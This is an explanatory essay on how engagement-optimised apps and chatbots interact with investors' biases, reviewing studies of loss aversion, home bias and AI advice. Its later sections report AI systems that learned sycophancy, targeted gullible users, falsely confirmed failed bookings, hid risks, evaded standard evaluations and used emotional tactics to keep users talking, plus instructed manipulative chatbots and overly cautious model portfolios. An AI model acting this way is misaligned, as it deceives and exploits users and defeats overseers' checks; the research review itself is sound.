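A game with such extreme odds is a poor model of a pension. *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking* (Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger, 2024) tested six versions of the game on 2,245 students in the Netherlands and Austria. Some had milder returns of +25% or −10%, some let gains carry over from round to round, and some lasted 30 rounds. In all six, students who saw results and made decisions less often took more risk than those who did so more often. In the version that combined all three changes, they put 12 percentage points more of their money into the risky asset.

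Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?*, had reached the opposite conclusion. Their participants invested in real mutual funds for a year, and seeing combined results did not lead them to hold more shares. When the researchers modified the classic game step by step, the effect disappeared if they changed the risky asset's returns or delayed the results by several days. Schwaiger and colleagues suggest that earlier studies had too few participants to detect the smaller effects that realistic returns produce. That could explain the result with changed returns but not the result with delays, since their own students typically finished in ten minutes and so faced no such delay.

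The classic game also changes two things together, how often people see results and how often they can revise their decisions. *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (2026) reports two large studies that varied them separately, and only the frequency of decisions mattered. If that holds for investors generally, a trading app makes people cautious mainly by letting them act at any moment, and alerts matter more because they give people an occasion to act than because they carry news.

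Evidence from real savings suggests that the way returns are displayed matters more. From 2010, Israel's regulator barred retirement funds from displaying returns for periods shorter than twelve months, though savers could still work out monthly returns from published figures. *The Display of Information and Household Investment Behavior* (Shaton, 2017) compared these funds with Israeli mutual funds, which the rule did not cover. Trading in the retirement funds fell by 30% relative to the mutual funds, and more money flowed into the riskier retirement funds. Shaton considers the results consistent with both myopic loss aversion and limited attention, since twelve-month returns are smoother and less eye-catching. Loss aversion fits the move into riskier funds better than it fits the drop in trading.

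Professionals seem to react the same way. *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, by Larson, List and Metcalfe, reports a field experiment in which traders who received price information infrequently invested 33% more in risky assets than those who received it often, and earned 53% higher profits.

The cost builds up slowly. Suppose frequent checking leads an investor to hold 40% of her savings in shares instead of 52%, a gap like the one among the students. If shares earn 7% a year and cash 2%, her savings grow by 4.0% a year instead of 4.6%. After 30 years, £10,000 becomes about £32,400 instead of £38,500. Holding more shares is riskier, so she is worse off only if she would have accepted the extra risk after seeing how shares tend to perform over 30 years.

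An app that chose its display by counting trades would have rejected the Israeli design.

### Do alerts about losses win?

Loss aversion should make an alert about a fall harder to ignore than one about an equal rise, so an app optimised for engagement could plausibly favour bad news. It would have plenty to report, since the market falls on almost half of all trading days.

Investors tend to look away when they expect bad news, which is known as the ostrich effect. *The ostrich effect* (Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi, 2009) explains this with a model in which paying attention to information increases its psychological impact, so people attend to good news to enjoy it more and avoid bad news to limit the distress. *Financial Attention*, by Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, found that investors' logins to their accounts fell by 9.5% after market declines. The study covered 1.1 million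 investors, according to Columbia Business School, and the "ostriches" among them were less likely to trade after a downturn. This may have protected them from overreacting, so an app that pushed bad news to them would not necessarily help them.

Investors may avoid their accounts after the market falls because they don't want to find out how much they have lost. *Attention Utility* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2025) shows that people also avoid looking at losses they already know about. The study used records of customers at Barclays Stockbroking, a large British trading platform, who had recently bought a share. Customers logged in more if the share had risen, even at weekends, when prices don't move. Among those who logged in on a Saturday, people whose share had risen on the Friday were more likely to log in again on the Sunday.

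Losses on the new share also reduced trading in customers' other shares. This effect disappeared, or nearly did, once the researchers accounted for logins, which suggests that people traded less because they were staying away from the app.

Account records can't rule out every other explanation, so the researchers also ran experiments. In the first, they emailed investors about the recent performance of a share they owned and offered to pay them to answer a survey about it. People whose share had gained were 20.8% more likely to take part than people whose share had lost. In a second experiment, doubling the payment had a smaller effect than whether the share had gained or lost.

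These findings suggest that the imagined investor who opens alerts about falls is an exception. An app that learned from logins would probably send most people good news and reserve bad news for the few who respond to it. Good news could still work through a bias, the investor's wish to look at her winners. If a pleasant alert brings her into the app, and being there leads her to trade, the company gains engagement and she pays the trading costs.

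Login behaviour is an imperfect guide to how investors respond to alerts, however, because an alert reaches an investor before she has decided to look. She might then act at once, or switch notifications off. The same price can also be presented as a loss or a gain. If she bought a share for £100 and it fell from £112 to £110 today, the alert could read "down 1.8% today" or "up 10% since you bought it". A company could randomise the two wordings and compare how many people open the alert, trade or disable notifications.

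Experiments on pay are a reason not to assume that the loss wording would work better. Some employers describe a bonus as money that workers already have and will lose if they miss a target. *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* combines the results of many studies of this framing. Loss framing raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations in laboratories but by only 0.02 in the field. The result may not apply to alerts, since opening one takes less effort than a day's work, but it shows that a framing effect can be much smaller in the field than in the laboratory.

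### Selling winners and keeping losers

Once investors are in the app, they tend to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost, a related habit called the disposition effect. They usually measure gains and losses from the purchase price, but *At the Top of the Mind* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Hume and colleagues, 2023) found that they also use the highest price a share has reached while they have owned it.

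Prospect theory offers one explanation for why investors sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. Suppose an investor bought a share for £100, it now stands at £120, and it is equally likely to rise or fall by £10 next. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, the £20 gain from selling has a value of 13.96, while the equal chance of a £10 or £30 gain from waiting has an average value of 13.77. She therefore prefers to sell. If the share stands at £80 instead, she prefers to wait, because the gamble hurts slightly less than the certain loss. The loss-aversion multiplier L affects neither choice. Both result from each further pound gained or lost mattering less than the one before.

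When gains are taxed, the habit of selling winners and keeping losers costs an investor money. Suppose she owns two holdings worth £1,000 each, one bought for £600 and the other for £1,400, and the tax rate is 20%. Selling the winner creates an £80 tax bill. Selling the loser creates no bill and gives her a £400 loss, which can save her up to £80 of tax on other gains. Selling the winner instead therefore leaves her up to £160 worse off this year, although some of that is tax she would have paid later anyway.

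An app can influence the disposition effect by changing when investors check their shares. Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and Loewenstein found in *Investor Logins and the Disposition Effect* (2024) that each login creates a new reference point, so investors compare the current price with the one they last saw as well as the one they paid. Investors are normally more likely to sell a share that has gained since purchase than one that has lost, but even a small loss since the last login cancels this difference. If the investor in the earlier example last saw her share at £112, its fall to £110 may be enough to stop her selling. Alerts that bring her back at different times would therefore lead to different sales, even with identical prices. It is not obvious whether more logins would strengthen or weaken the disposition effect overall.

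Selling winners may also encourage overtrading by making investors overconfident. Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026), in *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, propose that people judge their skill by the gains and losses they have realised, not by how their whole portfolio has done. Someone who sells only winners would therefore count only successes. Customers of a Dutch bank and participants in experiments who sold more often for a gain were overconfident in their investment ability. An app that congratulated users on each profitable sale would plausibly add to this overconfidence.

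### The cost of home bias

French and Poterba's 1991 estimates remain the classic measurements of home bias. They found that American and Japanese investors held well over 90% of their share portfolios in domestic companies, while British investors held 82%.

The cost comes from missed diversification. Suppose the home and foreign markets have the same expected return, a volatility σ of 18% each, and a correlation ρ of 0.6, so that they often but not always move together. If an investor puts a fraction w of her money in the home market, her portfolio's volatility is

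σ√(w² + (1 − w)² + 2ρw(1 − w))

The portfolio's volatility is 17.3% with 90% held at home and 16.1% with an even split. The investor could also reach 16.1% by moving about 7% of the 90/10 portfolio into cash. If shares earn five percentage points more than cash, that would cost her about £36 a year for every £10,000 invested. The benefit of diversifying depends heavily on the correlation. At 0.9, the two portfolios' volatilities would be 17.8% and 17.5%, so diversifying would hardly be worth the trouble in an ordinary year. Volatility doesn't capture the rarer case in which her home country's economy does badly for a decade and she loses her job while her house falls in value.

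French and Poterba also turned the calculation round and asked what investors would have to believe for their holdings to make sense. In the two-market example, w is the best choice only if she expects the home market to outperform by

γσ²(1 − ρ)(2w − 1)

a year, where γ measures her dislike of risk. With a moderate γ of 3 and 90% at home, the gap is 3.1 percentage points. Lower costs or taxes at home could justify part of such a tilt.

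### How a recommender copies familiarity

A recommender can reproduce home bias without data on where companies are based, through the same feedback loop that filled the alert app with news of falls. If a fund app starts with an even mix of domestic and foreign funds, and people open 12% of the domestic funds it shows and 8% of the foreign ones, 92% of its recommendations will be domestic after six updates.

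A system that suggests what similar customers own would favour domestic shares from the start, because it would be trained on portfolios that are already mostly domestic. Those portfolios would not show whether customers had considered foreign shares and rejected them or had never seen any.

An engagement-optimising system need not make home bias worse. In a music-streaming simulation by Schedl and colleagues, Finnish users got less Finnish music over repeated rounds. A broker also has less motive to exploit home bias than to encourage overtrading, because it can earn as much from a foreign fund as from a domestic one. A company gains from home bias only if familiar names bring in more clicks or purchases, which it could check in its own records.

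Chatbots that give investment advice can favour one country for a different reason. In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot 270 times how to invest $10,000, varying the investor's age and appetite for risk. Over 93% of the money the chatbots put in shares went to American companies, which made up 59% of a world index fund. The questions were in English and in dollars but named no country, so this tilt towards America would count as home bias only for an American. Winder and colleagues attribute it to training text that is mostly in English and full of American companies, which would explain the tilt without any reward for engagement.

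They also asked ChatGPT to avoid common mistakes such as a lack of diversification, which lowered the American share to about 80%, still far above the index's share. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) similarly reports that language models favour particular products, especially among individual stocks, and that prompts designed to remove the bias failed. Despite their American tilt, ChatGPT's and Gemini's portfolios performed about as well as the index over the following 18 months after adjusting for volatility, probably because technology shares were booming.

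### Advice built to diversify

Software can also counter these biases if its makers give it a different task. A robo-adviser asks clients about their goals, time horizon and tolerance for risk, calculates a diversified portfolio and rebalances it automatically. Many charge a percentage of the client's assets instead of a commission on sales, which removes the reward for extra trades. Feng, Li and Liu (2025), in *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*, warn that other conflicts of interest remain, such as steering clients into funds that the adviser's own company runs.

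Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi studied a portfolio tool at an Indian brokerage in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019). The portfolios of customers who had owned only a few stocks became more diversified and less volatile. Customers who already owned many stocks traded more, but their average performance did not improve. The tool reduced the disposition effect in both groups but did not eliminate it.

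Rossi and Utkus found that an American robo-adviser reduced home bias among people who had previously managed their own investments. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), summarising their work, reports that diversification and risk-adjusted performance both improved, most of all for investors whose portfolios had been poorly diversified. Customers chose to sign up, so part of the improvement may come from people who had already decided to invest differently.

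Robo-advice can also increase engagement. Choi and colleagues describe research by Bianchi and Brière (2026) in which introducing robo-advice in employee savings plans increased both attention and trading. The extra trades may have been worth making if they rebalanced people's portfolios, but a count of trades would not distinguish them from trades prompted by a prize draw.

### AI investment advice in 2026

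General-purpose chatbots have no such specialised design. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, note that one might expect chatbots in pursuit of engagement to validate people's biases. The researchers had about 1,000 American adults write requests for financial advice, sent the requests to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and simulated the lives of people who followed the answers every year from age 22.

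The advice was better than most people's current behaviour. Over 99% of the simulated people following GPT-5.2 owned shares, and they held about 65% of their savings in shares on average, mostly through diversified funds. They put little into individual stocks, gold or cryptocurrency. However, the advice relied on rules of thumb and let portfolios drift with the market when they needed rebalancing. Each request was a single message, so the study did not test what happens when a user argues back over a long conversation.

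These results provide little evidence about home bias. International shares came up in 0.1% of the requests and 12% of the model's answers, so most answers still left them out. The simulation's diversified fund follows the American market, so someone with no foreign shares could count as fully diversified.

An adviser who relies on a client's stated risk tolerance can also build her loss aversion into the recommendation. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) tested four OpenAI models on 1,000 invented client profiles and measured which details drove their recommendations. Across most of the models, stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, far more than age, income or the time until the money was needed. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, drew on a wider range of details. A client who has just watched her shares fall may understate the risk she can afford to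 take over 30 years, and a model that relies on her answer will recommend bonds. Requiring a web search improved diversification in all four models, but in three of them it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

*AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), a study from King's Business School, compared the portfolios that 190 professionals and nine language models chose for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models were more cautious than the professionals, but their caution did little to reduce long-term volatility. Under the most cautious model's recommendations, £100,000 grew to about £189,100 in 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the average human recommendation. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would cut the human figure to £190,300, removing almost all of the advantage. Some newer models, however, took more risk than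 the professionals, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched them.

People only partly follow such advice. Choi and colleagues asked 400 South Korean employees to invest an imaginary pension, then showed each either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio recommended by an AI model and let them revise their choices. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. The advice changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on their expected return per unit of risk.

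Following advice only partway may matter less for home bias, because the first steps towards diversification bring the largest benefit. Suppose the investor with 90% of her shares at home is advised to split them evenly and moves 37% of the way, to about 75% at home. In the two-market example, her volatility falls from 17.3% to 16.6%, about 60% of the reduction from following the advice in full.

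## Chatbots trained on users' approval

An investor who asks a chatbot whether to sell her falling shares can usually rate the answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If she already wanted to sell, she may well approve of an answer that agrees with her. She can't yet know how the decision will turn out, so her rating mostly reflects how the answer felt. A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings is optimising a form of engagement, and the training reflects her biases as well as her judgement. One likely result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

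### From a heart to a reward

A chatbot begins as a language model that has learned to predict text. Developers then train it further, traditionally using ratings from paid annotators who follow written guidelines. They can also use ratings from users, which are free and come from the people the product is meant to please.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta, Facebook's owner, used users' reactions to train its own chatbot. Users can attach a heart to a reply, though only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers collected a million replies, chosen so that 10% had hearts, and trained a second model to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart, given the conversation so far. This second model is called a reward model because its estimate serves as the reward. The chatbot writes four replies to the same prompt,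 the reward model scores them without a user present, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write replies like the one that scored highest.

Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot, giving hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and compared them in an A/B test on real users. The 0.1 version got 9.7% more hearts than the version with no heart reward, and the 0.3 version got 28% more. Both scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and the 0.3 version lost more helpfulness. The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. When the researchers optimised too hard for hearts, it kept signing off with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often send a heart at the end of a conversation.

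That trick is harmless, and the test did not measure whether users were worse off. The effect on refusals was less harmless. People rarely send hearts to a chatbot that has refused a request, so the reward model gave lower scores to refusals even when refusing was right. Users whose share of hearts among first-day reactions was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is a correlation, and people may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because it flatters them.

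### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, provided an early demonstration of what this kind of training can produce when some people approve of harmful answers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training and rarely misbehaved in their tests. Other language models played the users. The training repeated a simple loop:

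1. The chatbot talks to many simulated users.
2. The simulated users rate its replies.
3. Training makes replies like the best-rated ones more likely, and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely.
4. The updated chatbot returns to the first step.

The researchers tried this in four settings, and harmful behaviour appeared in all of them within a few rounds:

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
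|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a ticket | Good news, although the booking tool had failed | Report a successful booking, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky step | A pleasant experience after, for example, a first cigarette | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
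| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Only some of this behaviour exploits a cognitive bias. Agreement on politics appeals to confirmation bias, and encouragement to take drugs appeals to present bias, since the approval comes at once and the harm comes later. The false ticket confirmations took advantage of users' lack of information, because users could not see the error message and anyone would be pleased to hear that a booking had gone through.

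In these runs, all the simulated users were gameable, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy-style talk, because many people would prefer a difficult truth. So they repeated that setting with a mix of gameable and other users. The background notes implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else suitable advice. It also learned to tell the two groups apart when the notes did not describe anyone as gullible.

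An invented example shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose honest advice wins approval from 80% of ordinary users and 30% of gameable ones, while encouragement wins approval from 30% and 90%. If 2% of users are gameable, the average approval is:

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 79.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 31.2% |
| Encouragement for gameable users only | 80.2% |

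Treating the groups differently earns the most reward, so training favours it if the model can tell them apart. A developer watching the average would see a gain of 1.2 points, which looks like an ordinary improvement.

### Remedies and blind spots

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, check each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, although no version of the filter worked best in every case.

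In the booking setting, the filter led the model to stop reporting bookings that had not happened and start talking users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in bad weather. The filter had trouble recognising this as harmful. A customer would eventually discover a false booking, but might never suspect that a software error had caused the model to raise doubts about the weather.

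Standard evaluations failed to detect much of the change. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language, and the harmful models often scored about the same as the original model. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ at all. Adding safety examples improved some scores, but the model still encouraged gameable users. General tests contain few conversations with the users a model has learned to treat differently. Checking conversations like those used in training works better, but only the developer has them. The models they used as judges also failed to detect the subtler cases in these conversations.

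Asking the model to write out its reasoning before answering was not a reliable check either. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

The researchers decided what the simulated users would approve of, and they concede that the setting with risky steps was unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The main model was small, although the same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had more than three times as many parameters. The results show that a model trained on approval can learn to identify and target gameable users, but not how many real people would approve of such replies.

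### What real users approve of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used software to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might be distorting users' beliefs, making their value judgements for them or taking over personal decisions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though rates were higher when people discussed relationships and lifestyle.

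In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these three things received more thumbs-up ratings than average. This too is only a correlation. Users who want reassurance may both steer a conversation in a risky direction and rate it highly, and Sharma and colleagues allow that people may simply like handing decisions over. But training on those ratings would reward a system for such conversations either way. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On invented prompts, it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher, so it could not reliably offset the users' ratings.

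Other chatbots also tend to agree with users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than other people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Sycophantic answers also led people to trust the models more. The paper warns of a loop in which users return to models that agree with them and rate those models highly, and training on the ratings makes the models agree more.

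A warm reply can also be a good one. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) examined replies to people seeking moral advice and found that the replies classified as more socially sycophantic were also more receptive. Receptiveness is a style of conversation that helps people who disagree. A test that counts validation as sycophancy may therefore penalise a chatbot that acknowledges an investor's worry before advising her not to sell, even though that answer would deserve her approval.

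### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind much of ChatGPT. Three days later, it began restoring the old version. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus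 on short-term feedback.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, though none of those required before a launch measured sycophancy, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' impressions and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

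This is the clearest case from a real product of users' approval favouring the wrong behaviour, because users' ratings influenced the training and their reactions then helped the updated model pass its final test. It is unknown how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with the same update without the new reward. Its account also contains no sign that the model singled out gameable users, as the model in the simulation did.

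### Warnings for enthusiastic investors

In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) found no support for his preregistered prediction that chatbots would give a weaker warning to an investor who is excited about a fraudulent scheme than to one who asks neutrally. Weaker warnings would be expected if training on human approval makes chatbots agreeable.

The experiment consisted of 3,360 conversations with seven models about 12 investments, ranging from an index fund to outright frauds. The simulated investor asked for an honest assessment in half of the conversations and was already enthusiastic in the other half. On a scale from 0 to 5, the strength of warnings about frauds averaged 4.57 for neutral investors and 4.64 for enthusiastic ones.

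The investor then pushed back, for example by claiming to have done research or mentioning other people who had invested. GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.33 points and Llama's by 0.79, while Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger. Models reversed their position and endorsed the investment in only nine of 3,350 observations. Powdthavee also asked 1,201 members of the public to play the adviser. Before any pressure, they endorsed 13% to 14% of the frauds, while the models endorsed none.

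Part of this resistance may be general caution. The models endorsed only 44% of the low-risk investments, such as index and government bond funds, compared with 78% for the human advisers. Powdthavee suggests that safety training may override the tendency to please users when the signs of fraud are clear, but the experiment did not test this. The finding may not extend to ordinary mistakes, such as trading too often or buying only domestic shares, which break no rules and have no obvious warning signs.

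### Companions that resist goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. Many earn money from subscriptions, extras or advertising, so longer conversations can increase their income. Users often say goodbye before leaving, which gives the app a chance to keep them talking.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted briefly and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user's exit, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something still to come or ignoring the goodbye. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used these tactics.

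To test whether these tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five lines from the audit, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes.

| Chatbot's answer to the farewell | Average further messages | Average further time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
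| Guilt about being abandoned | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Pressure to reply | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Pretending to hold the user back | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as a 14-fold boost, but the baseline was low, at about one message for every four people. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, anger explained some of the extra messages that all five lines produced, and enjoyment explained none. In a sample of people who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as they might with a person.

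The hint, the most effective line, also seemed to carry the least risk for the company. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the chatbot pretended to hold the user back, and 43 after the hint, which was not significantly different from the neutral goodbye. A system rewarded for keeping people talking and penalised for losing them would probably settle on the hint. The hint works against users' stated wish to leave, though in this experiment it took little more than a minute of their time.

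AI companions can put more serious pressure on users in longer relationships. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The sample is too small to show how often this happens.

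Users can form similar bonds with general-purpose chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages, controlling for how far the conversation had already gone. Conversations also tended to continue for longer after the chatbot presented itself as sentient.

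These are correlations. Declarations of love might keep people talking, but people who are already attached also talk for longer and invite such declarations. The chatbot was far more likely to express romantic interest just after the user had done so, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. Many of the 19 users came from a support group or had appeared in news stories, so they are not typical.

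None of these studies shows where the behaviour came from. A designer may have instructed the chatbot to keep users talking, training may have rewarded the behaviour, or the model may have learned it from clingy partners in fiction. Auditors can try to infer a chatbot's response policy from its replies, but the same reply could have any of these origins.

### Learned exploitation and instructed steering

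Experiments in which researchers instruct a chatbot to steer people remove this uncertainty. They measure how well steering works when a chatbot is given a goal, but not whether training on users' approval would produce that goal.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o. A neutral version was told to help the user. A manipulative version had a hidden goal of promoting one harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. Participants rated four options before and after talking to the chatbot. Some chose among imaginary products, such as fitness trackers, where the bad options included a likely scam and a subscription with hidden long-term costs. Others considered how to handle emotional problems.

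| Version of the chatbot | Moved to a harmful option (purchases) | Moved to a harmful option (emotional problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures on purchases, which would make the effect smaller but still large. The list of tactics added nothing measurable, so a company would not need expertise in psychology to get this effect. However, the scenarios were imaginary and nobody lost money.

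In the emotional scenarios, 86.4% of participants found the manipulative chatbot helpful, almost the same as the 87.1% for the neutral one. A developer training on their approval would have learned almost nothing about which version had served them better. In the purchase scenarios, the gap was wider, at 86.8% against 97.5%, and some participants suspected a hidden motive.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, ran a larger experiment at the University of Bayreuth with small amounts of real money. Investors first decided how much to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two providers whose funds followed the same index. If an investor pays in x per period, and a provider charges a fixed fee β on each payment and a percentage α of the final value, the investor's result is proportional to

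(x − β)(1 − α)

Provider A charged 2 units plus 9% of the remainder, and provider B charged 6 units plus 3% of the remainder. Someone investing 45 units does better with A however the index moves, because A leaves 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 units and B leaves 39 × 0.97 = 37.8. Someone investing 100 units does better with B, which leaves 91.2 units compared with A's 89.2. The right choice does not depend on the investor's attitude to risk, so the experiment has an unusually clear standard.

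Some investors could consult a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote one provider at random. Others could consult a person who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular provider. The proportion who chose the better provider was:

| Source of advice | Adviser promoted the better provider | Adviser promoted the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot presented as neutral | 87% | 34% |
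| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Human with a commission | 80% | 49% |

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better provider. When the chatbot belonged to the bank, investors knew that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on their choice, but they did not know which choice would trigger it. This disclosure made no detectable difference. When the researchers asked the same model to find the better provider, it succeeded in 99% of 1,000 trials, so the chatbot's bad advice did not come from poor arithmetic.

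The chatbot may not have exploited a cognitive bias. The fees were hard to compare, and relying on an adviser who can do the sums is reasonable if the adviser is honest. Investors relied on the chatbot about as much when it was wrong as when it was right, and they had little way to tell which it was.

Exploitation is easier to trace when designers instruct a chatbot to steer users, or deliberately build in a model of a bias, than when the chatbot learns it in training. A reviewer could find and delete the instruction in the Bayreuth experiment, but the model that Williams and colleagues trained had no instruction to look for gullible users. If a bank trained its chatbot on fund sales, the chatbot might likewise learn to recommend whichever fund was easiest to sell, mainly to customers who don't check fees. A reviewer who read its instructions might find only a request to be helpful.

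## When exploiting a bias counts as misaligned optimisation

A bank chatbot that learned to sell costly funds to customers who don't check fees would be succeeding at the task its reward defined. Calling it misaligned is a claim about something else, namely that it works against the people it is supposed to serve. When a system raises engagement through a cognitive bias, four conditions have to hold for that claim to be true:

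1. The design leaves the user worse off, by a stated standard, than a realistic alternative would.
2. The extra engagement depends on the bias.
3. The user would reject the influence after learning how it works and thinking it over.
4. The system is meant to serve the user.

### Cases that fail one condition

Whether a design leaves someone worse off depends on what it is compared with. The investor who made six trades a month still did better than if she had not invested at all, but the fairer comparison is with an app that did not prompt her to trade so often, because the company could have offered that app.

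Suppose a savings app warns a user that she will lose her 12-week streak if she skips this week's deposit. The warning uses her loss aversion to bring her back to the app, but it doesn't exploit her, because she ends the year with more savings and is glad of it.

A gain in engagement depends on a bias to the extent that it would disappear without the bias. Let G₁ be the gain among people who have the bias, and G₀ the gain among people who lack it but are otherwise alike. The part that depends on the bias is

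G₁ − G₀

Suppose loss-averse investors open 26% of alerts worded as losses and 20% of neutral ones, while other investors open 21% of the loss-worded alerts and 20% of the neutral ones. The loss wording raises the open rate by six percentage points among loss-averse investors and by one point among the rest, so five of the six points depend on loss aversion. In practice, people who differ in loss aversion also differ in age, wealth and experience, which makes G₀ hard to measure.

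A system can fail its users without exploiting a bias. The padded repair videos in the two-selves model wasted viewers' time even though no impulse was involved, and the chatbot in the Bayreuth experiment led investors to the worse provider because they found the fees hard to compare. The right remedy depends on whether a bias is involved. A table of total costs would probably have helped the Bayreuth investors, but it may not help someone who panics at losses, because she may already understand the numbers.

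People can also lose money through an influence they accept. For example, a hobby trader might know that she pays £360 a year in fees, enjoy her trading app's prompts, and want to switch them back on if the app removed them. The prompts would harm her financially, but she would not reject them on reflection. Conversely, if a savings app frightened her with invented news of bank failures, she might end up richer and still object to the app's methods.

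When a system changes what people like, it matters when they are asked to reflect. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the long-run recommender's choices scored well against users' preferences at the time but below zero against their initial ones. A user's later approval therefore partly results from the recommendations she is judging. Asking her beforehand is also a problem, because people often come to enjoy things they would once have refused. The penalty in that simulation scored items against several sets of preferences rather than those from a single moment.

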